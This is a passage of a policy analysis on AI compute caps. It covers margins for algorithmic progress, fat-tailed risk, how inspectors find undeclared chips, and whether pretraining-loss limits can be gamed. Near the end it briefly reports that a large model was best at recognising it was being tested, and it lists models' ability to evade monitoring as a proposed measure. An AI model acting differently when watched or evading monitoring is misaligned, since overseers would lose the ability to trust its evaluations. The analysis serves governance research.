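The climate science website RealClimate (2021) points out that choosing a carbon budget takes at least two value judgements, about how much warming to avoid and how likely success should be. A compute cap also requires deciding which systems count as dangerous and how much risk of failure to accept, but the second decision affects a compute cap much more than a carbon budget. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 83% cuts the 1.5 °C carbon budget by 40%. For a two-year compute margin, the same increase would lower the cap about 30-fold on Scher's estimate and 11-fold on Epoch AI's.

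The Paris Agreement sets temperature goals but no probabilities, so governments and their advisers choose the odds. The usual standard is 67%, according to a text on the German science news service idw. If countries shared the world's remaining CO2 budget by population, Germany could emit 6.0 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of staying below 1.75 °C, but only 3.0 billion for even a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s remaining CO2 emission budget “rapidly shrinking,” say govt advisors* reports that the government's environmental advisers reached a similar figure of 3.1 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C. To stay within that budget, Germany would have to cut emissions steadily to zero by 2031, but its official goal was climate neutrality by 2045, with no separate target for carbon dioxide.

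A 67% standard allows a one-in-three chance of failure, compared with one in ten for a 90th-percentile margin. The higher risk may be easier to defend for the climate, where slightly exceeding a limit does slightly more harm, than for a compute cap, whose purpose a single dangerous system could defeat.

The stated odds also leave out some of the uncertainty. They account for uncertainty in the ratio of warming to emissions and in some feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, but not in how the climate will respond after emissions reach net zero. That response could shift the budget by 420 billion tonnes in either direction, more than twice the gap between the 50% and 83% budgets for 1.5 °C. A compute cap described as 90% safe would be misleading in the same way if the figure accounted for uncertainty about algorithmic progress but not about the danger level.

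Central estimates of the carbon budget also change. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) puts the remaining budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 130 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026, 370 billion less than the IPCC's figure for 2020. Emissions since then account for about 250 billion of the difference. Most of the other 120 billion comes from revised scientific estimates, and that revision is larger than the gap between the budgets for a 50% and a 67% chance.

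### Weitzman and Nordhaus on fat tails

A budget with stated odds of success does not measure how bad the outcomes would be in the remaining cases. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that those outcomes can dominate a calculation of expected loss.

The argument depends on how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes become more extreme. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they shrink so fast that an analyst can usually ignore the extremes, while in a fat-tailed one they shrink more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman showed that a fat tail can arise even when the underlying process is normal, because analysts have to estimate its standard deviation from limited data. Averaging over the possible values produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More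 data make the tail thinner but never remove it, because a sample contains few or no extreme events.

In standard economic models, an extra unit of consumption becomes much more valuable as people get poorer. Weitzman found that as disasters get more severe, this value grows faster than their probability shrinks. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

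Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He made the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The answer then depends on how much people value civilisation, which nobody knows. For example, if they value it at 1,000 times consumption per head, ten times a rough estimate for a single human life, they should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

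In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) agreed that extreme outcomes deserve attention but thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. Without a limit on losses, it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^-1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

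He also doubted that the tail was fat enough. Using economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated that the expected loss would be infinite only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He argued from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by at most about 12 °C, which would cut off the tail.

He also objected that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, the risk of them makes the future look worse but gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

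Nordhaus suggests testing whether extreme events control a decision by planning for rarer and rarer events and checking whether the best policy stops changing. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line to protect against a once-in-a-century earthquake. If planning for rarer earthquakes pushes the distance to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres without limit, extreme events control the decision. Nordhaus had found no convincing real case of this, though he listed asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities to watch.

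Extremes can matter a great deal even when the calculation converges. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

### A small chance of runaway progress

Weitzman's statistical point applies to algorithmic progress because planners have only a few years of data for judging how much the rate could vary. If we replace the normal curve for Scher's estimate with a Student-t curve suited to about five observations, keeping the same median and 90th percentile, the 95th percentile over two years rises only from 5.2 to 5.4 OOMs. The 99.9th percentile, however, rises from 7.4 to 12.0 OOMs, and the mean factor of progress goes from 250,000 to infinity.

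A small chance of runaway acceleration has a similar effect. The next table keeps the normal curve but adds a 2% chance that AI-automated research produces a much larger total. Both the probability and the sizes are illustrative.

| Runaway progress in two years (2% chance) | Margin at the 90th percentile (OOMs) | Margin from the mean of the factors (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 8 OOMs | 4.8 | 6.4 |
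| 10 OOMs | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 12 OOMs | 4.8 | 10.3 |

The 90th percentile hardly changes, because a margin at that level already accepts a 10% chance of failure. The mean of the factors fails Nordhaus's test because, once the runaway case is large, each order of magnitude added to it adds an order of magnitude to the margin. A guess about an unprecedented event would then determine the cap.

Nordhaus's objections help limit that influence. If a failed cap causes a fixed loss, however large, a 2% chance of runaway progress adds at most 2% of that loss to the expected total. And if progress could reach 10 OOMs, a cap that allowed for it would be even lower than the worst-case rule's cap, which is already unworkable. The possibility of runaway progress therefore shouldn't affect the size of the margin, though it does strengthen the case for restricting automated research itself.

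Weitzman's warning matters more when a margin could still cover the acceleration. Suppose there is a 2% chance of 6 OOMs of algorithmic progress in two years. Raising the margin from 4.6 to just over 6 OOMs would give up about 1.4 OOMs of compute and remove at least that 2% risk. This would be worthwhile if a failed cap were more than about 70 times as bad as giving up one OOM of compute. A planner who ignored everything beyond the 90th percentile would never make this comparison.

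### Where the comparison fails

Climate planners have much longer records than those available for AI progress. Forster's sea-level series runs from 1901 to 2025, and the acceleration is slow enough to follow. The sea rose by 1.7 millimetres a year between 1976 and 1995 and by 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2025, so the rate took about 30 years to double. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the pace of the company's AI progress may have doubled in about a year, and Scher's catch-up data cover only two and a half years.

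Even with long records, studies share some errors. Hunter cites an analysis that found 24 climate models contained only about as much information as eight independent ones. He therefore used the full spread of the projections as his uncertainty and did not shrink it to reflect the number of models. Planners likewise should not shrink their uncertainty to reflect the number of estimates of algorithmic progress, since several of them rely on Epoch AI's compute data.

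The sea also doesn't rise faster because a city has built a higher wall. Countries may cheat on a carbon budget, but their cheating doesn't change how much warming each tonne causes. A tighter compute cap, by contrast, could raise r by pushing researchers towards efficiency. If each OOM of margin raises r by c OOMs a year, the margin has to cover the progress that it provokes:

M = T × (r + c × M)

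M = r × T / (1 − c × T)

With r at 1.0 and T at two years, the margin is 2.0 OOMs if researchers don't respond at all. It rises to 2.5 if c is 0.1 and to 4.0 if c is 0.25. If c is 0.5 or more, no margin is large enough, because progress speeds up at least as fast as governments lower the cap. If losing experiments slowed researchers more than the incentive sped them up, c would be negative, and at −0.1 a margin of 1.7 OOMs would be enough. Nobody has measured c, and even its sign is uncertain.

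## When does a pessimistic margin become too costly or unenforceable?

A wide margin helps only if governments will accept the low cap it implies and can enforce it. Each extra order of magnitude of margin rules out a larger number of useful models. It also gives inspectors more places to watch, because smaller groups of chips can exceed the cap.

### What each order of magnitude costs

Chip rental prices give a rough cost for a training run. Scher and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 runs at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format called FP8, or about 10^15 FLOP a second. At that speed, a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 280,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual rentals was at $2.74 an hour for the H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would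 cost between $770,000 and $990,000 at those prices, close to MIRI's figure of around a million dollars. The table uses the lower price and Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost | Models near this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2,800 | $7,700 | small models that have so far seemed harmless |
| 10^23 | 28,000 | $77,000 | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator (just below) |
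| 10^24 | 280,000 | $770,000 | DeepSeek-V2 and the smallest Llama 3 (7 × 10^23) |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | $7.7 million | Inflection-2 and Meta's video generator Movie Gen; GPT-4 took twice as much |

These prices cover only chip time for the final run, not staff, data or failed attempts, but they are roughly the right scale. By this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $28 million, and Dario Amodei has said it actually cost a few tens of millions. Rental prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026.

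A cap of 10^25 FLOP would not affect most specialised AI. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level, none of them for biology, audio or game-playing. A cap of 10^24 would rule out new video generators on the scale of Movie Gen, and a cap of 10^23 would rule out a new model the size of the smallest Llama 3. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

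Whether each additional OOM of margin rules out more or less than the one before depends on whether governments count models or training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined how developers divided training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within one OOM of the largest used about 90% of the total, and those in the next OOM down used about 9%. Each OOM below that used roughly a tenth as much as the one above it. Since each model is also about ten times smaller, every OOM contains a similar number of well-known models. Lowering a cap by one OOM therefore forbids about as many well-known models each time, but the first OOM below the frontier accounts for most of the compute. The true number of models forbidden probably grows as the cap falls, because databases miss many small ones.

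Some of the loss is avoidable. The MIRI agreement would leave existing models in use and let its technical body approve exceptions, even above the strict limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Algorithmic progress also gradually restores the capabilities that the cap rules out. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, in two years a 10^24 FLOP run will do what takes 10^26 today. A wide margin therefore sacrifices the most at the start, when the danger is lowest.

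### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They look for it in three tasks: controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding undeclared chips.

Control of known facilities still works well when the cap is low. Inspectors monitor every chip in a declared building, and if they still have doubts, they can cut the power to the whole site. Tracking new chips also still works, because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Both tasks become more expensive as the cap falls, but neither suddenly fails at a particular cap.

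As the cap gets lower, finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

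The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one, but only four sites in the test were smaller. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Scher and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They think finding 100,000 chips is easy and finding 10,000 is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

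The number of candidate sites grows too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Electricity records are little help at the smaller size, since millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

Sales records can help governments identify who owns AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for old ones only when the agreement began.

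### From chips to FLOP

Inspectors look for chips, but the cap is in FLOP. A group of N chips, each performing s operations a second for t seconds, can complete a run of

N × s × t

If N is the largest group that inspectors might overlook and t is the longest a secret run could last, the result is the enforcement floor. A cap below this floor cannot be enforced reliably. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption about chip speed.

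| H100s | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Total in one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | 5 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days | 3 × 10^26 |

The first row shows how MIRI's hardware and compute limits work together. The 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about 730 days to reach the prohibited 10^24. MIRI says that a run this long would be unprecedented and that inspectors might detect it.

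The last row shows that satellites alone could do little. If they miss sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, a secret project could complete 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Among the strict limits in published proposals, only those set at 10^27 FLOP are higher than that. To enforce a 10^24 FLOP cap against a year-long run, inspectors would have to find every group of more than about 32 chips.

MIRI concedes that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". If inspectors can find only groups of 1,000 chips or more, the lowest enforceable cap for a year-long run is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times MIRI's cap.

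### Where the margin meets the floor

With a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, the two-year margins calculated earlier lead to caps that very different numbers of chips could break.

| Two-year margin | Cap (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Rental cost | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, central (2.0 OOMs) | 10^24 | 2 years | $770,000 | 32 |
| Scher, median (2.6 OOMs) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6 months | $190,000 | 8 |
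| Epoch AI, 90th percentile (3.4 OOMs) | 4 × 10^22 | 29 days | $31,000 | 2 |
| Scher, 90th percentile (4.6 OOMs) | 2.5 × 10^21 | 44 hours | $1,900 | 1 |

A handful of chips could exceed either 90th-percentile cap within a year, and no inspectorate could monitor every group that small. A small margin avoids this problem but may not last. The 0.86 OOMs from the 2024 pretraining study would put the cap at 1.4 × 10^25, which inspectors could enforce if they found every group of more than about 450 chips. But progress would use up that margin in ten months at Epoch AI's central rate of 1.0 OOM a year.

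The distance between the danger level and the enforcement floor is the most margin that inspectors can enforce:

enforceable margin = log₁₀(D) − log₁₀(floor)

For a year-long training run and a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, the largest enforceable margin is 2.3 orders of magnitude if inspectors can find every group of more than 16 chips, 1.5 if they can find only groups of more than 100, and 0.5 if they can find only groups of more than 1,000. If they can find only groups of more than 10,000, no margin is enforceable, because the lowest cap they could enforce is above the danger level.

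A cap below the floor still keeps law-abiding companies from openly building a dangerous system, and such companies may pose most of the risk. But it adds no protection against a secret project. If progress reached 4.6 OOMs in two years, 16 chips could train the dangerous system in 44 hours, wherever governments had set the cap. A tail rule can therefore require protection that a compute cap cannot provide.

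### Four ways to respond

Governments could lower the limit on the size of unmonitored chip groups. Scher and colleagues say that it might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Halving the limit would add only 0.3 OOMs to the enforceable margin, or less than four months of progress at 1.0 OOM a year. Barnett considers a hardware cap of five H100s, which would add 0.5 OOMs relative to the 16-chip limit. Both figures assume that inspectors can find the smaller groups, but this is the first task at which they would fail. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a lower limit would bring more small companies and university laboratories under inspection.

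Restricting research would lower r, if governments could enforce the restrictions, and could gain much more time than smaller chip limits. If r is 1.0 OOM a year, progress uses up a 2.3-OOM enforceable margin in 2.3 years, and halving r doubles that to 4.6 years. To get the same extension from chip limits alone, governments would have to cut the permitted group from 16 chips to less than a tenth of one chip. Barnett's list of innovations suggests that a cap alone is unlikely to slow research this much.

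Revising the cap more often shortens the period each margin has to cover, so the margin can be smaller. On Scher's estimate, the 90th-percentile margin for one year is 2.3 OOMs, which would put the cap just above the floor for 16 chips. But more frequent revisions don't stop the compute needed for a dangerous system from falling. At his median rate, it would reach that floor after about 21 months, and every later cap would have to be below the floor.

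The remaining option is to set the cap at the floor and state the risk that algorithmic progress will use up the margin. If a margin of 2.3 OOMs has to last two years, the chance of that is 39% on Epoch AI's estimate and 58% on Scher's. If it has to last only one year, the chances are about 1% and 10%. These figures don't account for any error in the danger level. Stating such odds in a treaty would be uncomfortable, but governments relying on a 90th-percentile cap that nobody can enforce would face the same risk without being told.

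### Would a low cap lead to a sudden jump later?

Critics of pauses argue that companies may keep buying chips to run existing models while a cap is in force, and could then use them for much larger training runs if the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this capacity for sudden growth an overhang and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

A wider margin makes the overhang larger. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2.7 OOMs above a 10^24 cap. If the stock of chips grew for two years as fast as the largest runs had before any cap, about 4.6-fold a year, the possible jump would grow to 4.0 OOMs. Under a cap at Scher's 90th percentile, it would be 6.6 OOMs. Any better algorithms researchers found in the meantime would add to the effect.

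A fast jump in capability could be more dangerous than steady growth. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adjust to each new level. The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

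AI Impacts replies that a jump can happen only if governments suddenly lift the cap or developers evade it, and only if progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the cap. The overhang does no harm while the cap stays in place and works. Governments can limit the size of each jump by raising the cap in steps.

Full catch-up is also unlikely. A developer learns from each large run how to do the next one, so a 10^28 run would go better for a company that had done a 10^27 run the year before. Companies under a cap would also miss some of the revenue, talent and AI research tools that larger models bring. If the treaty limited new data centres as well, construction would add a further delay. Very large data centres usually take one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Companies would avoid that delay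 if they had already built the centres to run permitted models.

Catching up does not always increase total risk, either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer approaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer's compute keeps growing during a pause, but safety research can continue too. In the *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* model, a pause prolongs the risk from the developer's existing system, then shortens the time the developer spends at later, more dangerous stages. A pause lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 of this period and raises it if it starts later. This holds only if the danger of training stronger models rises in proportion to speed. If the danger rises faster than that, catching up could add risk even after an early pause.

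The reply is weakest when a country openly leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only after years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, but they accept that a country with its chips intact could move quickly if it left before then. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might stretch that to a decade or more, but it would mean giving up much of today's AI. The agreement is probably most at risk of ending suddenly when the cap is below the enforcement floor, because governments that can't check on their rivals have a strong reason to leave first.

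## Should the margin be fixed in advance or follow measured progress?

A treaty can account for falling compute requirements in three ways. It can set one cap for its whole life, with a margin wide enough to last. It can lower the cap by a preset factor each year. Or the parties can measure progress at each revision and adjust the cap to match.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that an agreement lasts five years, the danger level starts at 10^26 FLOP, and the cap can change once a year. Suppose also that the progress rate r is constant but unknown, with Scher's distribution. The 90th-percentile margin is 2.3 OOMs for one year and 11.5 OOMs for five.

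A single cap needs all 11.5 OOMs of margin from the first day. The cap would then be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in a third of a second. Even with the median margin of 6.5 OOMs, one chip could reach the cap in under nine hours.

A schedule spreads the reductions out. If the cap falls threefold a year, it starts 0.48 OOMs below the danger level and ends 2.4 OOMs below. But this schedule is sufficient only if r is 0.48 or less, which has a 15% chance under Scher's distribution. A schedule based on his 90th percentile would lower the cap 200-fold a year.

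Under the measured design, the margin for each year is

M = progress measured so far + allowance for the coming year

The table shows how far below the original danger level the cap is in the fifth year, assuming the allowance stays at 2.3 OOMs and the measurements are exact.

| True rate (OOMs per year) | Margin needed by the end of year five | Single cap | Threefold-a-year schedule | 200-fold-a-year schedule | Measured each year |
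|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.30 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.30 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The measured cap still has to be lowered, and at the fastest rate in the table it falls as far as the other two pessimistic caps. Its advantage is that the reductions follow actual progress. If r turns out to be 0.65, the measured cap ends up 1.6 OOMs lower than necessary, while the single cap and the 200-fold schedule end up more than 8 OOMs too low.

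Revising the cap also limits the damage if progress is faster than the allowance. At 2.6 OOMs a year, a single cap with a margin of 11.5 OOMs would become too high after about four years and five months, and would be about 30 times too high by the end. A measured cap would be too high for the last six weeks of each year, but never by more than a factor of two. The parties could keep this from recurring by raising the allowance after the first year.

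### What a measurement can and can't correct

Real measurements contain errors. Suppose the parties measure the first year's progress with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. Combining that with Scher's standard deviation of 0.78 gives a new standard deviation, s, for the yearly rate:

1 / s² = 1 / 0.78² + 1 / 0.5²

so s is 0.42. If the measurement comes out at Scher's median, the 90th-percentile margin for the end of the second year falls from 4.6 OOMs to 3.7. One imprecise measurement is therefore worth almost a full OOM.

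This works only if the errors are random. Suppose the parties use a measure that leaves out post-training and always gives 0.43 OOMs a year when the true rate is 1.30. The cap would become too high during the third year and would be about 300 times too high by the end of the fifth. Repeating the same measurement every year wouldn't correct the bias.

The parties can measure the level of progress more easily than its trend. A change in trend takes a long time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the April 2024 acceleration mentioned earlier with data that run to late 2025, so parties that waited for that much evidence would have reacted more than a year late. To measure the level, they only need to know how much compute a given capability takes today. They can then correct the cap for past progress without deciding whether progress has sped up, and the trend affects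 only the allowance for the coming year.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the most prominent candidate for a shared measure. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

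*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the pace METR measured for 2026, the company's models would enter that range about two and a half months later.

In principle, a loss limit needs no margin for better pretraining algorithms. Under the scaling law given earlier, if algorithms become ten times as efficient, the compute a developer may use under a fixed loss limit falls tenfold, so nobody has to forecast r. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

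Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. His main objection is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3 described earlier. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds o1 and GPT-4.5 to the comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

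| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140. Under a treaty that used loss to revise its compute cap, measured progress during those years would have been almost zero, and the cap would not have changed.

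Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. According to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he lists several ways to make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by doing this. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower a score that measures the finished model.

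*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a loss measure, in which a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim points out that even honest figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

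A further problem, in Lorica's summary of Kaplan's argument, is that companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning while the limit was in force and use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan worries that heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models would be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

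Better training methods matter more for a margin. Larsen and colleagues warn that discoveries would accumulate unused under a loss limit. Someone could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would delay dangerous capabilities, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would suit a compute cap better than loss alone. But inspectors can't calculate r from a capability score unless they also know how much compute each model took, including compute for reinforcement learning.

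### Training a reference model

Inspectors could measure r more directly by training models themselves. Each year, a technical body would look for the least compute needed to reach a fixed score with the best methods it knew. If that took 8 × 10^21 FLOP one year and 5 × 10^20 the next, the requirement would have fallen 16-fold, or 1.2 OOMs. This would separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute, and no company could change the result by making its own models look worse. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,700, so a hundred attempts would cost less than a million dollars.

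The NanoGPT speedrun is already a small version of this test, and it shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of model. The contest's rate, with better data included, is 0.34 OOMs a year. If a treaty relied on that figure while the true catch-up rate was 1.30, progress would be underestimated by about 1 OOM a year.

A useful reference model would therefore have to be close to the cap in size. Its trainers would need to use post-training and learn from existing models, as a violator would. The test questions would have to stay secret and cover the skills the treaty is meant to restrict, or the measured gains could come from practising for the test.

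A team that searches every year for the way to train a capable model with the least compute is also doing the research that makes the cap obsolete. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which restricts such research, the team would need an exemption and very good security.

### Progress that nobody reports

All these measures depend on methods that inspectors can see. If a company or state finds a better method and keeps it secret, public losses don't change and the reference team doesn't use it. The true total is

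progress = measured progress + hidden progress

and the measured design leaves the second term out.

Companies already hide some progress from the public for a time. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, when its best released model scored 179.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, which would help with unreleased models but not with a project nobody knows about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that developers can get around almost any limit on research inputs by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. They could hide discoveries in the same way.

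A research ban would widen the gap between measured progress and secret progress. If measured progress stopped while secret researchers gained 0.5 OOMs a year, they would be 1.5 OOMs ahead of the official figure after three years. Reducing the treaty's allowance in response to the apparent slowdown would remove its only protection against them. The allowance therefore needs a minimum that doesn't depend on measured progress, although no data show how large it should be.

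### Lowering the cap quickly and raising it slowly

A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, so the parties could adopt a rule that lowers the cap at the first sign of faster algorithmic progress but raises it only after sustained evidence of a slowdown.

For example, suppose the yearly measurement again has a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. The parties increase the allowance if a single year's reading is above 2.0 OOMs, and reduce it only if two successive readings are below 0.65.

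| True rate (OOMs per year) | Chance of tightening in a given year | Chance of relaxing after the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost none | 57% |
| 1.30 | 8% | 1% |
| 2.60 | 88% | almost none |

The rule would usually detect a doubling of the rate within a year. If a single low reading were enough to relax the cap, the chance of relaxing it by mistake would be 10% a year if progress continued at the central rate. Requiring two low readings would cut this to 1% for any pair of years, but would often delay the response to a real slowdown.

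The drawback is that the cap tends to drift downwards. With an 8% chance of a false alarm each year, there is a 57% chance of at least one in ten years, and each takes at least two years to undo. The 2026 jump in OpenAI's loss could have been a false alarm. If gw is right that two years of delayed research arrived at once, the models really were better, but the steep slope was a poor guide to the following year. A treaty could limit the drift by letting an emergency increase in the allowance lapse after a year unless the next measurement confirmed it.

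The parties could also watch for signs that precede a change in the measured rate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research into better capabilities. A sharp rise in that share would be a reason to increase the allowance early. Larsen and Dean also propose capping the share itself, which would act on r directly. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

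A slowdown alone rarely justifies raising a cap. Methods already discovered don't disappear, so the compute needed for a dangerous system stays the same even if progress stops. The cap can rise only if the parties reduce the allowance for future progress or revise the danger level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a reason to revise the danger level: models above a threshold may turn out to pose little risk. Showing this requires evidence about the models themselves, which measurements of r can't provide.

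### Revision clauses in treaties and laws

Scher and colleagues would let the parties to the MIRI agreement change its compute thresholds during negotiations and after it takes effect. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more responsive if few parties have to approve a change.

Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties such as safety testing and reporting, so an outdated number does less harm than it would in a cap. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission can amend that figure without new legislation, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions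 every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already looks too high. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Since June, according to 机器之心, the company has wanted such thresholds lowered to 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

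Laws and proposals also differ in which compute they count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The EU act's recitals also include post-training and generating synthetic data. For a cap, the broader count is safer now that so much progress comes from reinforcement learning. It would also partly answer Kaplan's first objection to loss, because heavier reinforcement learning would use up the permitted FLOP.

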